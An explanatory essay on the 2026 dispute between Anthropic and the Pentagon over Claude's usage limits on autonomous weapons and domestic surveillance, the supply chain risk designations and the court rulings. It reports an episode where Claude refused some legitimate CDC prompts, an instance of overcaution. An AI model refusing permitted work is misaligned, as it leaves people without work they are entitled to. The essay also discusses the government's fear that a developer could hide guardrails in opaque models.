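# Can a Government Override an AI Provider's Usage Restrictions on National Security Grounds?

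## What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

Companies that develop large AI models restrict how their customers, including armed forces and intelligence agencies, may use them. A government differs from other customers because it is responsible for the country's defence and has powers over its suppliers that no private buyer has. If it decides that a company's restrictions interfere with defence, it can buy from another supplier. It is less clear whether it may also exclude the company from government work or compel it to supply the model without the restrictions. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon raised this question in the United States.

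Anthropic supplied its AI model Claude to the US Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for anything the law permits. Anthropic agreed but insisted on two exceptions, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 the Pentagon formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a legal label that lets the government exclude a supplier from certain systems because somebody might sabotage or manipulate its products. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

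### Three layers of restriction

A provider can limit a model's use at three levels, and much of the argument depends on which level someone means.

The first level is training. Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and intentions, so the model will decline some requests regardless of what the contract says. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit's ruling in the case, notes that Anthropic has disabled Claude from making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also notes that Anthropic trains the model to conform to a "constitution", a set of written principles on matters such as weighing helpfulness against harm. The second level is a system that runs alongside the model, detects harmful activity in real time and sometimes steps in. These two levels are safeguards, meaning technical measures. The third level is the usage policy,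 in which the customer promises not to use Claude for certain purposes. A usage restriction of this kind does not physically prevent the customer from breaking that promise.

From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, rather than the public version of Claude. It reached these models through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the August ruling in San Francisco, gives the fullest account of how the three layers applied to Claude Gov, and neither side disputed these facts. The monitoring layer only recorded a risk score for prompts, which Anthropic could not see, and it could not block a request or change how the model behaved. The usage policy was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber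 operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those two bans and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with the model.

The two courts' accounts differ on the restrictions built into Claude through training. The D.C. Circuit wrote that restrictions Anthropic encodes into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The San Francisco court examined one such episode from 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the commercial model, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The episode is poor evidence about Claude Gov, but it shows that a safeguard can obstruct a government user whose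 work nobody objects to.

Once the Pentagon has installed a model, the model does not change. Anthropic cannot reach into a deployed copy to alter it or shut it down. It has to train a replacement, which cloud companies and the Pentagon then test before anybody uses it in operations. (In court the government ended up resting its case on what Anthropic might build into a future version.)

The two limits in dispute belonged to the third layer. They were contractual promises that the Pentagon asked Anthropic to give up.

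### The demand for "all lawful uses"

Both bans were in Anthropic's usage policy throughout the time the two sides worked together before their dispute. The Pentagon first brought Claude into military operations in 2024, according to an April 2026 court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a Pentagon security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and Claude received the government's highest cloud security authorisations for unclassified work in June 2025. The court also said that in July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and that in August the General Services Administration,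 which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, agreed to make Claude Gov available to all three branches.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing the department, its contractors and its subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to drop the last two.

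The parties used "lethal autonomous warfare" to mean that Claude would identify an object as a military target, judge that the conditions for attacking it were met, and launch the strike without a person taking those steps. Anthropic objected mainly because it believed Claude could not yet do this reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake.

Anthropic had a similar worry about surveillance, that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user intended. Its larger argument was that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that the drafters of existing law did not anticipate. If so, an "all lawful uses" clause would not protect against such surveillance, because it rules out only what the law already prohibits. This helps explain why the two sides exchanged draft language for three months, from December 2025 to early March 2026, without settling the matter.

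Anthropic's reasons for its usage limits have different implications for how long the limits should last. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the Pentagon in a January email that the company's proposals were based on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing the military's expertise. Anthropic also maintained that giving up the limits would undermine its founding purpose. The first reason would no longer apply once the models became reliable enough, but the second might still apply, so the Pentagon had some cause to wonder which one Anthropic was relying on.

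The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement, according to a Fox News report that the radio station WFMD reposted. The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any say in how the military used its product. In a statement of 5 March, quoted in Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), the department said that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". The two sides' stated positions therefore differed mainly over who should have the final say on the military's use of Claude in 2026, and much less over what that use should be.

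Two episodes increased the Pentagon's distrust, and accounts of both differ. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the company's red lines. Michael later described this as Anthropic claiming a role in approving operational decisions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as an offer to make exceptions to the usage policy, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other control over operations.

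The other episode began when an Anthropic executive, not named in the record, commented to a military software vendor on Claude's use in an operation. Michael took the comment as questioning whether the use was proper. The D.C. Circuit, apparently describing the same events, wrote of a dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude in an ongoing overseas operation. It said the dispute left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform as needed. The San Francisco court instead stressed that, before the Pentagon took any action against Anthropic, Amodei had told it the company did not object to that use.

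### From the ultimatum to the designations

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, made the demand general policy in a memorandum directing that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. The same month, Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on AI abuses within democracies, and newspapers began to report on the negotiations.

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. The only detailed account comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, but the government did not dispute it in court. Hegseth said Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He added that none of the Pentagon's many other vendors had raised such concerns, and that none would ever hold a veto over the department. He said that if Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February, the Pentagon would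 designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supply for national defence, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. He had already offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it concluded Anthropic was the wrong one.

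At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on his platform Truth Social telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that the department "must have full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose" and directed his staff to designate the company a supply chain risk. He also announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, but required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

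These orders applied to much more than weapons and intelligence. *Anthropic vs. DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, a repost of the San Francisco court's first decision, includes two examples from the judge: the National Endowment for the Arts could not have used Claude to design its website, and a company that used Claude for its customer service chatbot could not have been a defence contractor. Agencies began to comply the same day. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models, and within a week Treasury had removed them and Homeland Security's leadership had ordered firewall blocks.

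Hegseth then signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the Pentagon announced that the designation was effective immediately, as Fortune (2026) reported, and its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days.

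Removing Claude was slow, partly because the United States was by then at war with Iran and using it there. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-March that even starting the transition would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

### Two designations, two courts

The Pentagon had made two designations, under separate statutes. One was under Section 3252 (10 U.S.C. § 3252), a defence procurement law that originated in 2010, which lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems. The other was under Section 4713 (41 U.S.C. § 4713), part of a 2018 supply chain security law, which lets the head of an agency bar a supplier from the agency's contracts and from subcontracts for the agency's work. The statutes define supply chain risk in similar but not identical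 words.

A challenge under the 2018 law must be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic could challenge the Section 3252 designation, along with the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted, in an ordinary federal trial court. It therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in Washington and one in San Francisco, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

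| Date in 2026 | Court | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | San Francisco | Judge Rita Lin issues a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that blocks the Section 3252 designation and the two posted orders |
| 8 April | Washington | A panel of three judges refuses to suspend the Section 4713 designation during the case, but speeds the case up |
| 27 August | San Francisco | Lin grants Anthropic summary judgment, a decision without a trial, on most of its claims |
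| 25 September | Washington | The panel upholds the exclusion under Section 4713 by two votes to one, with Judges Katsas and Rao in the majority and Judge Henderson dissenting |
| 13 October | Washington | Anthropic asks the panel or the full court to rehear the case |

Both rulings can stand at once because each court reviewed a different designation. But they are hard to reconcile, since the judges looked at much the same conduct and disagreed about whether the government had acted on a real security concern and whether it had violated the Constitution.

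### The position in December 2026

*The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Lin's final order permanently blocks the Section 3252 designation and the measures Trump and Hegseth announced on 27 February, but leaves the Pentagon free to pick another supplier. The Section 4713 designation remains in force and bars Anthropic from the Pentagon's supply chain as a contractor or subcontractor. The resulting exclusion is much narrower than the one Hegseth announced. A defence contractor may buy Claude for business unrelated to the military, but may not build it into what it sells to the Pentagon.

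A week after the August ruling, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, described the administration as not entirely in agreement about the company.

The D.C. Circuit has yet to decide whether to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the September ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take it up. The prediction is weakly supported, because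 it relies on only three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed pro-executive rulings.

On 2 April, the government appealed the March injunction in the San Francisco case to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Both sides then asked the court to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. The D.C. Circuit has now ruled, but its ruling is not yet final because of the rehearing petition. Any appeal from the August judgment would also go to the Ninth Circuit.

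The Pentagon has stopped using Claude, according to a BBC report of 5 October relayed by the Korean journalist 정 (2026) in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. The department had planned to stop by the end of August but missed that date because Claude was embedded in so many systems. One was the Maven Smart System, a Palantir-run data platform that used Claude to sort and analyse intelligence. The Pentagon has meanwhile expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI. If Anthropic wins on rehearing, it could compete for Pentagon work again, but the Pentagon would not have to buy Claude.

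## The case for government control of lawful military use

The Pentagon and Anthropic both accept that the military makes military decisions under elected civilians. Pentagon officials concluded from this that a supplier may not forbid a use the law allows. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, made this argument to reporters in February 2026, while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. He said that Congress writes bills, the president signs them and agencies write the regulations, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). He called it "not democratic" for a single supplier to impose policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed", and said he would not allow it.

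The dispute soon became personal, with Michael accusing Amodei on X of wanting "to personally control the U.S military" (Fortune, 2026). But the case for government control does not depend on anything about Amodei and would apply equally to a supplier the administration liked.

### Who answers for the use of force

If an American strike kills the wrong people, the president and the secretary of defence have to answer to Congress, and voters can punish the president's party, but they can't vote out Anthropic's board. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, O’Neill (2026) gave the institute's view that officials accountable under the Constitution should decide how the country fights, and that "operational control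 can't rest with a private permission structure".

Michael added that the law already restrains the military, citing surveillance laws that Congress had passed and regulations on autonomy that the Pentagon had issued over many years. On this view, an "all lawful uses" clause still leaves plenty of limits in place. Michael said that he wanted guardrails too, as long as they were "tuned for military applications". The surveillance laws are the stronger of his two examples, because only Congress can repeal them, while the Pentagon can rewrite its own regulations on autonomy.

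If the law already limits military use of AI, a private company that sets stricter limits is making a decision that belongs to the public. This holds whether or not Anthropic's two limits are wise. A supplier with different politics might forbid using its model to defend a particular ally, and many people who applaud Anthropic would then want the government to prevail.

This argument is weakest in assuming that Congress has chosen to permit whatever it has not banned. Amodei told CBS News that the law has not "caught up" with some uses of AI. Michael's answer on surveillance, given to Pirate Wires (2026) in early March, was that AI companies themselves buy databases and scrape the internet on a huge scale, so it was "sort of nuts" to tell the Pentagon that it could not. That shows some inconsistency by the companies, but it doesn't show that Congress ever considered the question. An AI company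 also lacks a government's power over the people whose data it collects.

The remaining, practical argument is that commanders have to know before an operation what their equipment will do. Michael described a night attack by hundreds of drones on a sleeping base, which only an AI-directed laser could stop. He said Anthropic agreed to an exception for that case, and the two sides then looked for others. He objected to this process, saying, "I can't know every exception for a three-million-person department". Even if a supplier grants every request, somebody still has to foresee each case and ask.

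### The January 2026 memorandum

Hegseth turned this position into purchasing policy in his 9 January AI strategy memorandum to senior leaders and commanders (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the Pentagon needed models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and ordered "any lawful use" language added to AI contracts within 180 days, by early July. In the same passage he forbade models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, so he was concerned with how companies train their models as well as with their contract terms.

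Hegseth's reasons in the memorandum differ from Michael's. He hardly mentioned democratic accountability and argued mostly that the military must move quickly. He wrote that military AI is a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably a model does what people intend. He wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release. He also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. It is unclear whether the board could waive the autonomy regulations Michael cited, but the possibility makes those regulations look less secure as a substitute for a supplier's limits.

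Two features of the memorandum help the government's case. It names no company and applies to every AI vendor, which suggests a general policy rather than a grudge, although Hegseth signed it during the talks with Anthropic. It also sets no penalty for rejecting the clause, so a company that refuses only fails to meet the Pentagon's terms.

### The "operational veto" charge

Hegseth went well beyond the memorandum when he announced Anthropic's exclusion on 27 February. He wrote that the company's true aim was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", in a post reproduced by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Sharon Swingle, the Justice Department lawyer who argued the Washington case in May, spoke of "an operational veto" on lawful uses, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block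 US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

The charge rests largely on the talks of December 2025. Michael told Pirate Wires that he asked about a barrage of hypersonic missiles that left 90 seconds to respond, too little time for a human to act. He said Anthropic's side replied that this might be an exception, "but just call me every time something happens". Anthropic has called the account "patently false", while Michael says that 20 people in the room could confirm it.

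Even if Michael is right about the conversation, Anthropic could not have blocked the launch, because its limits were only contractual. If a commander had fired without calling, the Pentagon would have breached a usage policy, but the missile defence would still have worked. Michael also said that Anthropic was open to automation in Golden Dome, the planned missile shield. "Veto" therefore overstates what his account describes, which is a duty to ask permission. A military could still reasonably refuse to accept that duty.

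Michael's other evidence concerned the raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. He said that an Anthropic executive contacted Palantir afterwards to ask how Claude had been used, and implied that the company might withdraw the software or add a guardrail to stop an operation. Anthropic says this is false and that it has had only routine technical discussions with its partners. The government's lawyer gave a different account in July, telling the San Francisco court in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* that the executive had questioned an operation still in progress, according to live notes by Parloff (2026). Unless Michael and the lawyer were describing separate conversations, at least one of their accounts is wrong.

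The government's argument changed as the cases went on. In March its lawyers warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour "either before or during ongoing warfighting operations", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. The evidence on access to deployed models ruled out the claim that Anthropic could do this during operations. By the May hearing, Swingle was stressing a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*.

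Thayer (2026) made a more careful version of the charge in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute. Thayer argued that a supplier may endanger operations by being able to withhold, change or attach conditions to technology the military depends on, even if it never intends sabotage. This is the most defensible form of the argument, because the Pentagon will need later versions of Claude if it relies on the current one, and Anthropic decides what goes into them.

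### How far a model resembles a weapon

A company that builds missiles does not choose their targets. Michael's complaint follows the same logic. He saw no point in a company selling AI to the Department of War and then barring the department from using it for "Department of War things". The comparison fits the two disputed limits fairly well, since both were promises about what the customer would do with a product it already had. An installed copy of Claude also stays as Anthropic delivered it, much like a missile in a depot.

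The comparison with a missile maker fits less well because Claude is a general-purpose product. A missile's maker designs and tests it for a known job. Claude can summarise a report, write code or pick out a target, and Anthropic may have good evidence about how well it does the first two but little about the third. Makers of ordinary equipment routinely state limits on what their products can safely do, such as the load an aircraft can carry, and they aren't accused of taking over command. The Pentagon can reasonably reply that a pilot can exceed a rated load in an emergency and answer for it later, whereas Anthropic's clause prohibited the use outright. A warning about reliability would have left the decision with the commander. A warning suits the limit on autonomous weapons better than the one on surveillance, where Anthropic's main worry was what the law permits.

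Unlike a rifle, an AI model can also refuse a request. The Justice Department's James Harlow made this argument at the July hearing, citing the prompts that Claude had declined at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. He added that a buyer can take a rifle apart to check that it meets the specification, but cannot inspect a large AI model that way. Judge Lin asked whether drones were really so different, since any shipment might contain self-destruct software. Harlow answered that AI models are far larger and more opaque, and that every new version gives the developer another chance to add a guardrail without the buyer noticing. Hegseth's 30-day target makes this problem worse for the Pentagon, which would have to replace models more often and have less time to test each one.

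If buyers cannot see inside a model, they have good reason to care whether they can trust the company that trained it. But this applies to every AI supplier, including those that accepted the Pentagon's clause. The government told the San Francisco court that it feared hidden changes to Claude "regardless of" its contractual rights. Judge Lin took that as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the government's measures just by signing. Removing a usage restriction settles who has the right to decide how the military uses a model, but the Pentagon still would not know whether the next model will do what a soldier asks.

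### Could the Pentagon have bought elsewhere?

Anthropic responded to these arguments by saying that a dissatisfied customer can leave. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) lists the ordinary tools for doing so. An agency can end a contract because ending it is in the government's interest, negotiate with the main contractor to remove a subcontractor, or decline to award future work to a company it finds not "responsible".

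It would have been hard for the Pentagon to stop using Anthropic's models. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, reported that defence leaders had realised how indispensable Anthropic was and saw the risk of losing access. According to the Washington Examiner, Claude was once the only model the military used for sensitive intelligence and combat operations. Swingle told the appeals court that the Pentagon chose the designation over milder measures because it had to act quickly.

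Dependence on one supplier is a good reason to find a second and plan the changeover, but a poor reason for an emergency exclusion, especially one that kept Claude in military use for up to six more months. Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and within days of the break the Pentagon announced a deal with OpenAI. This objection would no longer hold if every leading developer imposed the same limits, which had not happened in 2026. In that case, the Pentagon would have no alternative supplier, and a few companies would in effect have set military policy for the country.

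### Two years under the same limits

The Pentagon had also used Claude under these limits since 2024. Michael replied that his predecessors had made a bad bargain. He took over the AI portfolio in August 2025, read the contracts and found "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do", including a ban on using Claude to plan missile or bomb strikes. He told Pirate Wires that the Biden officials who signed the first deals had been "asleep at the wheel". Hegseth also wanted to deploy AI models much more widely than the early deployments had, to all three million civilian and military staff.

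A new administration is entitled to ask for new terms, but the government's two years of accepting the old ones make it harder to believe that they were dangerous. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign in the government's record that the Pentagon had identified any supply chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March 2026, three days after Hegseth announced the exclusion. Michael's complaint about 25 pages was also much weaker by then, because Anthropic had given up all but two of its restrictions.

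### Refusing, excluding and compelling

Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) makes a comparison with a conservation-minded company that sells animal traps to the National Park Service on condition that the agency uses them only to relocate animals. The agency then asks for "any lawful use", and the company suspects that it wants to kill wolves and coyotes to benefit ranchers. The company refuses, and the government penalises it. Few people would mind if the agency bought other traps, but the penalties need a separate defence.

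Supporters of the Pentagon often use the accountability argument to defend three different powers: refusing Anthropic's product, excluding the company from other firms' defence work, and compelling it to supply Claude. Nobody in the dispute denies that the Pentagon can refuse the product. Anthropic wrote in its brief that it had never challenged the department's right to choose its contractors, and Lin assumed that right in the ruling. If elected officials are responsible for how the military fights, they can set their terms and refuse to buy from a supplier that rejects them.

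The government's lawyers sometimes described its actions as if it had only stopped doing business with Anthropic. In March they wrote that Trump had told agencies to end their business relationships with Anthropic only after the company refused to lift its restrictions, and that the refusal was "conduct, not protected speech", according to RTÉ's *Trump administration defends Anthropic blacklisting in US court*. But in an announcement on the day of Trump's order, Hegseth went further and told other companies whom they could deal with.

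Excluding Claude from other firms' work requires an additional justification. When a contractor builds Claude into a military system, Anthropic's limits come with it, so the Pentagon could refuse to buy Claude and still depend on it through Palantir. The D.C. Circuit upheld an exclusion of roughly this scope in September. The reasoning does not apply to a contractor's civilian business, and Harlow conceded in July that Hegseth had no legal authority beyond the procurement actions listed in the statute.

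Compelled access is the hardest of the three to defend on grounds of accountability. O'Neill came close to endorsing it when she argued that a company which sells into the defence system and markets itself as indispensable cannot then decide when the country may use its technology. But her colleague Thayer wrote in August that a company may "decline its business" with the government. Control over military decisions covers how the armed forces use the tools they have. The government needs a statute to make a private company hand over a tool, and Michael's objection to policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed" applies to the Pentagon too.

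## The case for letting providers set limits

A private company ordinarily decides what it sells and on what conditions. Websites and online platforms have long had acceptable use policies, and Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it has never offered any customer a model without one. Anthropic's supporters give four reasons why the armed forces should be no exception: the maker knows where its model fails, either side may refuse a deal, a firm need not take part in what it thinks is wrong, and a supplier's limits protect the public where the law has not caught up. They tend to treat these reasons as one argument, although the reasons justify different limits and two of them conflict.

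### Why Anthropic drew these two lines

Amodei gave Anthropic's reasons on 26 February 2026 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because current AI models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them and the guardrails they would need did not exist. But he wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense", and he called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

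This limit could therefore be temporary. Amodei's statement didn't name a test or error rate that would lead Anthropic to lift it, so the Pentagon would have had to rely on the company to decide when to do so. An agreed test would have made the limit easier for a military customer to accept.

Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, but wrote that mass domestic surveillance was "incompatible with democratic values". As an example, he said the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little by itself, but AI can automatically combine them into a picture of each person's life, for a whole population.

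This objection would remain if models improved, and would probably grow stronger, because the main danger comes from a system that works. Congress could make the limit redundant by banning such surveillance. If Congress expressly authorised it instead, Anthropic could no longer say that the law had merely fallen behind, but it could still object that the surveillance violates people's rights.

### What the maker knows

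One argument for letting providers set limits is that they know their products, so a usage restriction works as a kind of safety rating. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told the San Francisco court that using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare would put American troops and innocent civilians "at unacceptable risk". The free speech group FIRE quoted his declaration in *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), which it filed with the Cato Institute and others.

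Kaplan was speaking for his own company, but some of its competitors' employees have also supported its position. *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) describes a brief that nearly 50 Google and OpenAI employees filed in their personal capacities. They wrote that the best available systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting". *OpenAI, Google Workers Back Anthropic In DOD Usage Feud* (Briseño, 2026) reports that employees of the two companies made a similar case to the San Francisco court in June. These employees had no obvious commercial reason to help a rival. However, they chose to take part, and engineers who disagreed had little reason to write to a court, so their views may not be typical of their colleagues'.

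Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude, so it learns little about how the model performs in military conditions. The Pentagon knows those conditions and tests the models itself. Anthropic stressed in its appeal brief that the government puts every model through "rigorous and multilayered testing" before deployment. Its aim was to show that nobody could easily hide sabotage in Claude, but the testing also gives the Pentagon grounds for its own view of when Claude is reliable enough. The Pentagon should want to hear Anthropic's warnings, but that doesn't mean Anthropic should make the final decision.

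A developer's knowledge of its product also gives much less support to the surveillance limit. Anthropic told the court that Claude was not "safe" for that use either, but the reason it gave was the gap in the law. An AI developer may be right about that gap, but knowing how to train a model gives it no special authority on privacy law.

### The right to walk away

Nearly 150 former judges, appointed by presidents of both parties, wrote in a brief that "no one is trying to force the Department to contract with Anthropic", KVIA reported. In an April brief quoted by the Society for the Rule of Law, former senior national security officials also accepted that the Pentagon could choose a different product. Anthropic itself said that if the two sides cannot agree on how to work together, "then they should not work together".

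A general who thinks Anthropic's limits are absurd can still agree that a supplier may decline a contract. Because this argument does not depend on whether the limits are wise, it cannot show that the Pentagon should have accepted them. Under the same argument, the Pentagon has as much right to leave as Anthropic does.

The retired military leaders who backed Anthropic were mostly defending this principle. There were 22 of them, including former secretaries of the Air Force, Army and Navy, according to Newsday. In passages quoted by Lima-Strong and Hendrix, they focused on the penalty, which they described as "retribution against a private company that has displeased the leadership", and argued that government actions without a legal foundation weaken a military "grounded in the rule of law". They also feared for the military's partnerships with technology companies. In the Washington appeal,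 former service secretaries again objected, calling it dangerous for civilian leaders to warn businesses away from an American company for reasons other than national security, according to MLex's *Former US military secretaries say designating Anthropic risk weakens military* (2026).

These people have had to depend on contractors, and they evidently did not regard a supplier's refusal as an attack on the chain of command. Former CIA director Michael Hayden signed a separate letter, reported by Gizmodo, which reserved the supply chain risk label for companies "beholden to Beijing or Moscow".

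Walking away is harder when one side depends on the other, as the Pentagon did on Claude. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, promised to keep supplying the model during the changeover at "nominal cost", with help from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as necessary. That would prevent a sudden loss in the middle of a war. But the terms Anthropic had offered for this period still contained the two limits, so the Pentagon would have had to keep accepting them until it had a replacement.

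### Conscience

Amodei said that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree, which made its objection a moral one and not only a preference about contract terms. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company expected under Delaware law to pursue a public benefit as well as profit. In its appeal brief, the company cited *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby*, a 2014 Supreme Court case about a business whose owners had religious objections to a legal requirement. It used the case to argue that companies like itself often have missions based on ethical principles.

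Fourteen Catholic scholars developed the moral argument further in a brief (Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists, 2026). Catholic just war teaching requires a person to judge whether an act of force is proportionate to its military purpose and respects the immunity of noncombatants. The scholars hold that these are practical judgments, "not mere pattern matching", and that a weapon that selects and attacks targets without meaningful human oversight can never meet this requirement. They also oppose mass surveillance because it gives a remote central authority the power to monitor and judge people whom families and local communities know better.

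The scholars would reject autonomous weapons "even if shown to be perfectly reliable", and they pointed out that Anthropic would not reject them in that case. Anthropic's weapons limit is closer to an engineer's refusal to certify a bridge than to a conscientious objection. The engineer may feel strongly about refusing, but will sign once the bridge is sound. The surveillance limit is a better example of a conscientious objection, because Anthropic thinks the use itself is wrong.

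When a firm supplies a general-purpose model, refusing on grounds of conscience to take part in surveillance is hard to separate from controlling what a customer does with a product it already has. A company that disapproves of missiles can decline to make them, but Anthropic has no separate surveillance product to withhold. The same Claude that summarises reports could also sort through Americans' phone records, so Anthropic has to attach a condition if it wants to supply the model for the first purpose and stay out of the second.

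Other critics thought Anthropic's restrictions were too weak. Four rights groups filed a brief supporting neither side, arguing that the ban on fully autonomous warfare overlooks the danger to civilians from semi-autonomous AI, according to Tech Justice Law's *Statement* (2026). Lima-Strong and Hendrix report that the groups said the Pentagon's use of Claude left people too little time to judge whether targets were lawful, and accused both parties of war crimes in Iran. The accusation is not a court finding. Their narrower point is still a good one, because an officer who approves a machine's targets without time to check them keeps a human involved, as Anthropic requires, but adds little judgment.

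According to Fortune (2026), nearly 900 Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their companies' leaders to refuse government requests to use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous lethal targeting.

### A check where the law lags

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) argued in a brief attached to *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) that "all lawful uses" would protect Americans poorly. The brief begins with data the Pentagon already buys. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, acknowledged in a 2021 memorandum that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. Its staff needed only internal approval to search the data. Other parts of the military bought location data harvested from a weather app and from Muslim prayer and dating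 apps.

The main federal law on access to stored communications, passed in 1986, requires agencies to get a warrant, court order or subpoena before demanding certain data from communications and computing companies. It does not cover data brokers, which collect and sell such records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police needed a warrant for a week of a suspect's phone location records. The Defense Intelligence Agency has called that decision "narrow" and says it does not address purchased data. An agency can therefore buy phone location data without names, then use an AI model to match the phones to their owners and add the owners' browsing and social media posts. The ACLU and CDT argue that no statute clearly forbids this.

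Supporters of provider limits also argue that the executive often decides in secret what "lawful" means. For nearly a decade, the National Security Agency collected records of almost every American phone call under a law that covered records "relevant" to an investigation. The public did not know that officials had interpreted "relevant" to include practically all call records. A company that agrees to "all lawful uses" also accepts secret interpretations like this one.

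Much of this evidence comes from the government's own documents, so it is hard to dismiss as alarmism by campaigners. It shows what the law may allow, but not that the Pentagon planned to use Claude this way, and the department denied any interest in mass surveillance. Still, if the department had no such plans, it would give up little by promising not to use Claude this way.

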